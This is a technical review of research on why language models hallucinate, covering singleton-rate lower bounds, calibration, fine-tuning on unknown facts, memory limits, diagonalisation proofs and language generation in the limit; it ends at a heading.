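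Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have all the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each described a scientist and named two candidates. The description fitted both except for one fact, which ruled one of them out. The researchers also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the relevant facts.

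Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting chose wrongly 24% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both factual questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell to 0.2%. More reasoning also helped, but mainly when the model knew both facts:

| Model | Wrong when both facts known | Wrong when at least one unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% → 2.6% | 39.7% → 28.9% |
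| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 6.0% | 41.3% → 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% → 6.3% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% → 2.6% | 19.0% → 27.3% |

*The first figure is for low or no reasoning and the second for high reasoning.*

The results for Claude and DeepSeek are consistent with reasoning helping a model combine facts but not replacing missing ones. GPT-5.2 gained little either way. Gemini did slightly worse, though it had very few errors to begin with and had helped write the questions. The models had to choose between two names, so guessing would have been right half the time, and the test doesn't show whether they would have abstained if allowed.

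Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in the training text. For example, when asked whether Fermi or Einstein did not formulate special relativity, a model may choose Einstein because his name is so strongly associated with the theory. The researchers found similar errors in everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models suggest walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

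Hu and colleagues' mathematical argument for this explanation is weak. It assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't affect which of the two candidates seems more plausible, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also had no access to the training text, so they couldn't measure how common each association was. Using Wikipedia data as a proxy for fame, they found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They conclude that the link between a person and a particular fact matters more than fame in general. That is plausible, but testing it would require counts of those links in the training data.

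### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Post-training can teach a model to answer when it lacks the facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a model on a smaller set of examples. According to Chakrabarti's summary, they counted a fact as known if the model's most probable answer was correct, and found that fine-tuning on unknown facts encouraged hallucination.

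Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the question "When was Rosa Lindqvist born?" and the answer "14 March". If the model has already learned the date, the example mostly trains it in how to present information it has learned. If it hasn't, training can reduce the loss by making the model memorise this one date, or by making it more likely to name some date whenever anyone asks for a birthday. The second change also leads the model to give false answers about people whose birthdays it has never seen.

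Hu and colleagues cite the same study when discussing how hard it is for models to learn new facts through fine-tuning. If models pick up the habit of answering faster than they pick up the facts, fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge. According to Chakrabarti, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) showed that in training more generally, hallucinations emerge along with factual knowledge rather than after it.

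Whether a training example is harmful depends partly on the model. Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, and those answers may contain facts that are new to the small model. This might help explain why so many very small models answer almost every question on AA-Omniscience and get most of them wrong, though nobody seems to have tested that directly. Developers could reduce the risk by first testing the small model on each question and, where it can't answer correctly, changing the training answer to "I don't know". They would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a larger one could answer more of the questions, and training it on the same replies would teach it to withhold those answers.

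## The statistical lower bound from facts seen once

Before training a model, developers can estimate how many facts it will lack by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this count to prove a lower bound on how often certain models make false statements. The bound holds for models of any size, even if all the training text is true. But it covers only base models and arbitrary facts, and a model can avoid it by declining to answer.

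### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a reader draws N notices at random from an archive of birth notices, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people appear in the archive often and others rarely. The missing mass is the probability that her next notice will be about someone she hasn't seen yet. She can't calculate it directly, because it depends on people she has never heard of. Alan Turing devised an estimate that uses only the notices she has drawn, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of draws that are about people who came up exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 draws are about such people, the next notice has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

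To see why this works, take one notice out of the pile at random and compare it with the rest. It is about someone new only if that person came up exactly once. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a notice would be new to a reader who had seen all the others, and the next draw should be new about as often. In symbols, if p(x) is the probability of drawing fact x, the averages over many samples are

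missing mass = Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))^N

singleton rate = Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(N−1)

These never differ by more than 1/N. A single sample can stray further, and the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a limit for that too. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap is no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For a million draws and 99% confidence, that is about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the frequencies of the facts.

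The singleton rate is the share of draws, rather than of distinct facts, that appear only once. If 100 notices include 20 people who appear once each and 10 who appear eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. The estimate also relies on random sampling. Copying every notice in the sample would reduce the singleton rate to zero without adding any new birthdays.

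### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models in a simplified setting. Each training document is drawn independently at random and contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. The model writes without a prompt, and nothing in the training text helps it tell which of the statements it hasn't seen are true, as with posts about who had what for lunch, where and why.

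Kalai and Vempala also assume that the model is calibrated. This means that if we group all possible statements by the probability the model gives them, the model's total probability for each group matches that group's share of real text. If facts missing from the training sample make up 20% of real text, a calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to statements outside the sample. Almost all of that probability goes to false statements, because they vastly outnumber the true ones and the model can't tell them apart.

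With probability at least 99%, the bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. For lunches, H is so much larger than F that the third term hardly matters. If half of all posts about lunch appeared only once, a calibrated model would fabricate about half of the lunch posts it wrote.

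The bound doesn't imply errors on facts that appear several times or that follow from a rule, as sums do. Kalai and Vempala argue that references to published papers appear several times, because even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. The same may well be true of court decisions. If so, the bound doesn't explain the invented cases in legal briefs, which are the best-known hallucinations.

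Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. Slow learning could also contribute. The bound holds even for a model that remembers every fact after seeing it once, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many repetitions to reach their full capacity. A real base model could therefore make many more errors than the bound requires.

### From writing to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Both versions rest on a link between generating responses and classifying them. A model gives a probability to every possible response, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by labelling the likely responses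 valid and the unlikely ones errors. If no classifier can distinguish valid responses from errors well, no calibrated model can avoid generating errors.

The simplest case has no prompts. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Real text follows a distribution p that assigns probability only to valid responses, and the model has its own distribution p̂. The error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

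The classifier calls a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists half of real text and half of errors picked at random, each equally likely. Let m be the share of the test it gets wrong, and let T be the set of responses it calls valid. Then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. This last term is the gap between how often the model produces responses in T and how often real text does.

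Each half of the test counts equally, so 2m is the share of real text outside T plus the share of errors inside T.

- Every error inside T has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors inside T is no larger than the probability the model gives them.
- The share of real text outside T is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to everything outside T.
- Some of that outside probability goes to errors. The rest goes to at most |V| valid responses, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so it can't exceed |V|/|E|.

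Adding these together shows that 2m is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

A model that has never seen Rosa Lindqvist's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is less than 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the real date, which makes m one half. T has zero probability under both real text and the model, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's true error rate is 364/365. Both are 99.73% to two decimal places.

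Missing facts are only one reason a classifier might fail. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun that settles it comes earlier in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. In a modern example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can fix such an error, but no model can work out a birthday missing from its training text.

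### Why training keeps δ small

A developer could reduce the loss of a model with a large δ by making one simple change. Multiply the probability of every response in T by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) · ln s + ln[1 + (s − 1) · p̂(T)]

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. Unless δ is zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training should leave δ small in any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

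Suppose a model produces responses in T 70% of the time, but those responses make up only 60% of real text. Setting s to about 0.64 removes the gap and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per response. If the gap were only one percentage point, removing it would lower the loss by about 0.0002 nats. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the model to remove large gaps but little pressure to remove what remains of small ones.

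The gap δ compares the model with all the text the developer could have sampled, not just the training set. A model that only reproduced its training examples would make no errors if they were all true. But with a missing mass of 20%, its responses would cover only 80% of real text, so δ would be 20% and would cancel the missing mass in the bound. The model would also give zero probability to any new document, so its loss on new text would be infinite. A developer who checked the loss on text held back from training would reject it.

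OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument. The base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This evidence is indirect, since a model's confidence is much easier to calibrate when it chooses between four options than when it writes freely.

### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed list. Real text either gives that answer or abstains. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it, not counting abstentions. N is the number of examples about facts of this kind, which is far smaller than the number of tokens. With sr for the singleton rate and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the theorem gives, with probability at least 99%,

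err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the bound by treating the birthdays of unseen people as if they were drawn at random after training. This changes nothing, because the training data contained no information about those dates. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for one of these people. It rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365, and on average it accepts a share k/365 of the wrong ones. These two error rates add up to 1 for any k, so the classifier does no better on unseen people than a coin toss. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

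There is also an upper bound. A learner can memorise every birthday it sees and pick a random date for everyone else, abstaining as often as real text does. For this learner δ is zero, and with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

These are the results for a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person:

| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the best-known learner |
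|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

With a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a calibrated model, much weaker than the 20% that summaries usually give. But the singleton rate is within about 1.1 points of the missing mass, with 99% confidence. Most of the 11.8-point correction comes from cautious steps in the proof, so the model's actual error rate would probably be much closer to 20% than to 7.7%.

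### Escaping the bound

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The theorem helps explain why the model lacked the date, but not why it answered. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, which could have taught it to abstain. The researchers attribute its failure to abstain to tests that reward guessing.

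Abstaining avoids errors but increases δ. A model that recalls every birthday in its training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else would make no errors. If the missing mass is 20% and real text contains no abstentions, all of the model's responses are in T, but only 80% of real text is. δ is therefore 20%, and the lower bound falls to zero or below.

That model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because it is certain only of dates that are right. It fails the theorem's test because it says "I don't know" more often than people do in the training text. For this reason, the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is easy to misread as implying that an assistant with honest confidence estimates has to state falsehoods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give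 the extreme example of a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theory also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. That seems right for errors in the training text, which a model may repeat, but not necessarily for a mismatch in topics. If the text is full of obituaries of little-known people but users mostly ask about celebrities, the missing mass for their questions will be smaller than the singleton rate of the text.

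### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025; journal version February 2026) tested the original bound on bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the item before it and are simple enough to train by the thousand. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

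An error rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose as well. With a singleton rate of 100% and an error rate of 50%, the bound only requires miscalibration to be at least about 50 percentage points.

Some of these errors probably occurred because a bigram model uses only the previous word to choose the next. After writing "comedy", it can't use the name of the film it is describing, so it may add the year of another comedy, even if it has seen both films many times. With the number of records fixed, fewer repeats also mean more distinct films to mix up. The rise therefore fits the theory, but it doesn't show that missing facts caused all of it.

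Miao and Kearns explored whether the bound could be turned into an equation that predicts the error rate from the singleton rate and miscalibration, but the coefficients varied too much with the type of model, its size and the data. They did prove a more practical version of the bound. Miscalibration depends on the true distribution of text, which developers don't know, so Miao and Kearns replaced it with √(D/2) and corrections for sample size. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training data, which developers can observe.

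They also tried to reduce errors by deliberately worsening calibration. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an older Google model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The share of false statements in the model's free writing fell by roughly 40%.

This remedy improves average accuracy when the model chooses its own subject, but it doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. The researchers think that repetition makes the model more confident about the repeated facts, so it writes about them more often and less often about facts it barely knows. When they prompted the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition began, whereas under ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

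The 40% figure also doesn't apply to GPT-2, which is closer in design to current assistants. Repeating examples late in training increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, while repeating them early reduced false statements by 8% to 10%. The initials and employers of the paper's two reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not an entirely independent check on their theory.

### Innovation

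Giving up calibration doesn't prevent a model from hallucinating if it still makes new statements. Das and Srivastava proved this in *Innovation* (May 2026), using Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and show that a model with any rate above zero almost certainly hallucinates. A model with a rate of zero can't hallucinate if its training data are true.

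Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, U the number of statements the model hasn't seen, and g the innovation rate. With probability at least 1 − γ,

error rate ≥ g · (1 − K / (γU))

If K is a millionth of U and a model puts 10% of its output into new statements, then with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of those new statements are false. The model can't avoid this by concentrating its probability on a few new statements, because it has no way to identify the true ones, or by spreading it over many, because nearly all of them are false.

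Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on how much data the model trained on. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate false statements. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out with an additional assumption that Das and Srivastava didn't need. More data can still help by reducing how often a model has to go beyond what it has seen.

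Das and Srivastava also derived much weaker bounds based on the missing mass. One of them divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a missing mass of 20% and a billion true statements, it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about two in ten billion, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for a sum, because a model that has learned to add can get new sums right. The framework also counts anything that never occurs in the source as false, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that isn't on Wikipedia.

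Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' output that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether the text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors in modern models.

### Discovery

A scientific discovery is also a statement that the training data don't contain. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, changed the assumption responsible. In their version, existing knowledge makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. Each of these candidates has a probability of being true between a and b. For every false candidate a model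 proposes, it can then expect to propose between

a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b)

true ones. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, that means between about two and nine false proposals for each discovery. A laboratory that can test proposals cheaply might accept those odds, but a lawyer looking for precedents could not.

The singleton rate also limits how much of a model's output can consist of discoveries. If the model is well calibrated and the sample is large, the expected share is between

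a · (1 − r) · sr and b · sr

Here r is the fraction of the model's new statements that are not plausible candidates. With the same a and b, a singleton rate of 20% and r = 1/2, discoveries would make up between 1% and 6% of the output. Nobody knows the values of a and b in a real science, so we can't yet use these formulas to predict how many discoveries a model will make.

The researchers tested the direction of the effect by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B on data with singleton rates from 0 to 100%, keeping the number of examples the same. In one task, the models had to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the other task, the models had to find a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern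 of activity in three cell types. In both tasks, models trained on data with higher singleton rates found more of the right answers.

False proposals also increased when Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the older copy of the database. More reasoning raised the number of discoveries but didn't remove the advantage of a higher singleton rate. That advantage disappeared when the model was trained for three or five passes through the data. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, and the theory predicts that higher calibration error should weaken the effect.

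In the materials task, a singleton was a set of chemical elements, rather than a single fact, that appeared in only one training example. A higher singleton rate usually meant that the model saw a wider range of chemistry, which might by itself lead to more discoveries. To control for this, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 sets of elements. Discoveries still increased as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 40%.

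That check holds variety fixed, but raising the singleton rate also gives the remaining sets more examples. At a singleton rate of zero, every set of elements has two examples. At 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The model might have made more discoveries because of the singletons, or because it saw more examples of the other sets. A test on materials related only to the singletons could help separate the two explanations.

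## Proofs from limited memory, computability and language generation

The singleton bound applies even to a model that remembers everything it has seen. Other proofs trace errors to different causes, such as limited memory, the limits of computer programs in general, or training on only true statements. Several are in papers whose titles describe hallucination as inevitable or impossible to control. Under most of these proofs, a model can still avoid false statements by abstaining or saying less, and few imply anything about how often a model will err.

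### Too little memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats a model as a function that takes a claim, such as "Rosa Lindqvist was born on 14 March", and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be one of the facts it learned. The facts are a random selection from a much larger set of plausible claims, so no pattern distinguishes them from the rest. Any claim missing from the training data counts as false, even if it is true. This removes the difficulty behind the singleton bound, because rejecting a claim that was not in the training data is always correct. The only constraint is that the model has a limited number of bits for storing which claims were in the data.

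Programmers have long had the same problem with lists too big to store. A Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, uses a row of bits that all start at zero. To store an item, the software computes several positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to one. To look up an item, it computes the positions again and accepts the item if all those bits are ones. The filter never rejects an item it has stored, but it sometimes accepts one it hasn't, because other items have set the same bits.

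Any such filter has a minimum size. Suppose it must accept all n stored facts and may accept a share ε of all other claims. Imagine a numbered list of random filters, each of which accepts any given claim with probability ε. The chance that a particular filter accepts all n facts is εⁿ, so a search must try about (1/ε)ⁿ filters to find one that does. Writing down that filter's number takes n · log₂(1/ε) bits, or log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. No method can use fewer bits when the facts are a tiny share of all claims.

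With 8 bits per fact, ε is 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so the filter accepts an average of 364/256, or about 1.4, false dates for each true one. (The exact minimum for this error rate is slightly lower, at about 7.6 bits, because one date in 365 is not a negligible share.) An ordinary Bloom filter is less efficient. With 8 bits per fact, it accepts about 2% of false claims, or nearly 8 false dates per person.

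If the model only had to answer questions about a fixed list of people, it could avoid these errors by storing each birthday exactly, which takes about 8.5 bits per person. Recognising people who aren't on the list is harder. A filter that accepts one false claim in 256 will accept at least one of the 365 dates for about 76% of them. Reducing that share to 1% would take about 15 bits per fact.

Guo and Li extend this result to judges that give scores. Let P(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and Q(x) the share of false claims that receive it. The minimum memory is then

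bits per fact = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / Q(x)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If facts and falsehoods get the same scores, the divergence is zero and the judge needs no memory. For the filter above, P(accept) is 1 and Q(accept) is ε, so the divergence is again log₂(1/ε).

They then worked out which scores give the lowest log-loss for a fixed amount of memory. With B bits per fact, the best strategy is to give the same score x\* to every fact and to a share q = 2^−B of the false claims, and to give the remaining false claims zero. No confidence threshold can filter out those false claims scored x\* without also removing every fact.

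The shared score need not be high, however. If training gives the average loss on facts w times as much weight as the average loss on false claims, the best score is

x\* = w / (w + q)

With 8 bits per fact and equal weights, that confidence is 99.6%. If the weights instead reflect the actual proportions, with one true birthday to 364 false ones, it is only 41%. The model is then well calibrated, because 41% of the dates it accepts are true. But a user who wanted only claims that are more likely true than false would get no answers.

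Guo and Li conclude that the best use of limited memory is to hallucinate, not to abstain or forget. This depends on the loss they chose, which becomes infinite if the model gives a fact a score of zero. For plain yes-or-no decisions, their theorem allows forgetting. If the model rejects a share m of the facts it was trained on, the minimum becomes

bits per fact = (1 − m) · log₂[(1 − m) / ε] + m · log₂[m / (1 − ε)]

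A model allowed to reject half of its facts can use the same 8 bits per fact to reduce ε from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 262,000. It would then accept a date for only about one stranger in 700. A developer who can tolerate frequent abstention can therefore make false acceptances very rare without adding memory. Eliminating them would still take unlimited memory as the number of possible claims grew, unless the model rejected everything.

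### Experiments on memory

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. As the theory predicts, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' error levels, and the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. Giving the true strings more weight in training made the models recognise them more confidently but also accept many more false ones. When the true strings had a low weight, the scores of both true and false strings spread out instead of forming the sharp clusters that the theory predicts.

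They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They trained only a small set of added parameters. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably reduce the memory required. These models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, roughly a tenth of what the small transformers stored.

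The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine how many bits a model devotes to a particular group of facts. Guo and Li suggest that models use most of their capacity for grammar and reasoning first, because learning them reduces the loss more. Nobody has measured the bits per fact for a large commercial model, so the theorem can't yet predict such a model's error rate. Guo and Li also trained the models in their experiments on labelled false claims, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. An assistant usually has to produce an answer rather than judge one claim at a time.

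### Truths that contradict every model

A model could also have unlimited memory and still be wrong about something. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. The argument has four steps:

1. Make a numbered list of models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. A model is a computer program, so the list can include every model that finishes within some set limit on its running time. Further training of a model just leads to another entry on the list.
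2. Make a numbered list of all possible questions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
3. Define the true answer to question sᵢ as the first answer, in alphabetical order, that none of the models h₁ to hᵢ gives to it.
4. A program can compute this truth by running the first i models on question sᵢ and choosing a different answer. Yet h₁ is wrong about every question, h₂ is wrong about every question from s₂ onwards, and so on down the list.

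Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training. But the correct answers to these questions are defined only to contradict the models, and nobody needs a program to predict them. Rosa Lindqvist's birthday doesn't change when a model guesses it correctly, and a finite table could hold the birthdays of everyone who has ever lived.

According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), Xu and colleagues count any inconsistency between a model and the truth as a hallucination. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. The theorem therefore shows that no model can have perfect accuracy on every conceivable set of questions, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues'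 program never states them, because it abstains whenever its database and calculator can't supply an answer.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) published *Hallucinations are Inevitable but Statistically Negligible* in reply to the proof. Karpowicz summarises their result as showing that errors can become negligibly rare if the training data are good and plentiful enough. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that people rarely ask. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 words and answers all others correctly. If one question in a million is that long, its error rate is one in a million. The condition on the data is hard to meet for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, though, because a model can't infer them if they are missing from its training text.

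Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) based a related argument on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Karpowicz notes that their argument mostly concerns whether a model can detect its own errors, which is a different question from how often it makes them.

### Learning from true examples alone

Pretraining shows a model what people have written without labelling which statements are false. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied what a learner can achieve from correct examples alone. In their game, an adversary secretly chooses a language, defined as an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each string, the generator has to produce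 a valid string that it hasn't seen, without being told whether it succeeded. The generator wins if it makes no more errors after some point, however late.

Suppose the strings are integers. The valid numbers are either all integers or all those from some unknown starting point upwards. The adversary reveals 7, then 3, then 12. The valid numbers might start at 3, start at −50 or have no starting point, but 13 is valid in every case. The generator can therefore always win by adding one to the largest number revealed so far, without having to identify the language the adversary chose.

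The learner can't reliably identify the language from examples. In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold studied in 1967, that is its task. Suppose the possible languages are the whole numbers from some starting point upwards, or all the whole numbers, including the negative ones. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses that the numbers start at 0, which it must eventually do because they might. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses −1, then reveals −2, and so on. Over the whole game, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer is that there is no starting point, but the learner never stops making wrong guesses.

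Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for any countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be arranged in a numbered list. At step t, their method takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that lack a string the adversary has revealed. A remaining language is critical if it lies inside every remaining language earlier on the list, so each critical language lies inside the previous critical one. After enough examples, the true language becomes critical and stays so, and all later critical languages lie inside it. From then on, a generator that always picks strings from the last critical language produces only strings in the true language, even though it can't tell which language is true. But the last critical language may be a very small part of the true one.

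### Validity against breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) observe in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a program that writes only "I am a language model" never hallucinates, so they also require breadth. Their generators produce a set of strings at each step, and this set must eventually contain every valid string the generator hasn't seen and no invalid ones.

In the number game, a generator could offer every number above the smallest one revealed so far. These numbers are always valid, and if there is a starting point, the adversary eventually reveals it and the generator then covers everything above it. If there is no starting point, the generator always misses infinitely many numbers. A generator that offered all whole numbers would then have full breadth, but it would offer invalid numbers whenever there was a starting point. Gold's argument shows that no generator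 can eventually achieve both validity and full breadth in every case. Whenever the generator limits itself to numbers from 0 upwards, for example, the adversary can reveal −1 and start again.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for every collection in which a learner can't identify the language. Their proof covers any generator that writes one token at a time, including all current language models, and it also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju constructed a collection for which no generator of any kind can have both validity and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas then proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) that any generator can achieve full breadth only for collections in which a learner can identify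 the language. Allowing a generator to miss finitely many strings makes the task possible for a few more collections, but not for regular languages, a simple class that programmers use for search patterns.

False examples remove the conflict. In the number game, a generator could offer all whole numbers until it received an example labeled invalid, such as −60. It would then offer only numbers above the smallest valid one so far, and would eventually be exactly right. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both true and false examples, breadth is possible for every countable collection. They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. But in Gold's version of that result, the feedback eventually covers every possible string, which is more than any developer could provide.

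### Partial coverage and continuing errors

The conflict is milder if a generator has to cover only part of the language. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recall their earlier proof that, for any countable collection of languages, a generator that produces one string at a time can stop making errors and still cover at least half of the true language. No higher guarantee is possible, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them.

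In the number game, early errors can help. Suppose the generator claims the number just below the smallest one revealed whenever the adversary reveals a new smallest number. If there is a starting point, the smallest number can change only finitely many times, so the generator makes only finitely many errors. If there is no starting point, and the adversary reveals −1, −2, −3 and so on in order, the generator claims each number from −2 downwards before the adversary reveals it. A generator that took no risks would never claim a negative number, because each one would become certain only when the adversary revealed it.

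A generator that covers half of a language on average could still leave out whole topics, so Kleinberg and Wei considered a stricter requirement, that it cover a minimum share of every sufficiently large region. Under this requirement, the best guarantee for some collections is zero, and any value from zero to one half is the best possible for some language in some collection. When the strings are points on a line, one generator can achieve the best guarantee for every candidate language at once. With two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one language may have to do worse for another. The case with more dimensions seems more relevant to language models, which represent text in many dimensions, but the result concerns infinitely many strings and nobody has tested it on a real model.

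Other work allows errors to continue forever. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to produce the most preferred strings promptly. It reports that strict validity then rules out broad coverage, while a generator that makes rare errors can have useful guarantees on both. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) measured the share of steps on which a generator errs in the long run. This share can be zero for countable collections. But for every rate above zero, they found an uncountable collection, one too large to put in a numbered list, for which that rate is the lowest a generator can achieve. For another collection, an adversary can prevent a generator from ever producing a valid string.

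Arbitrary facts resemble the uncountable collections. If each person in an endless series can have any of 365 birthdays, no numbered list can contain every combination, and learning a million of the birthdays reveals nothing about the next one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's encouraging result therefore applies much better to grammar, where examples narrow down the possibilities, than to biographies. The game also requires the generator to answer at every step, whereas a real assistant can say that it doesn't know.

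### Karpowicz's impossibility theorems

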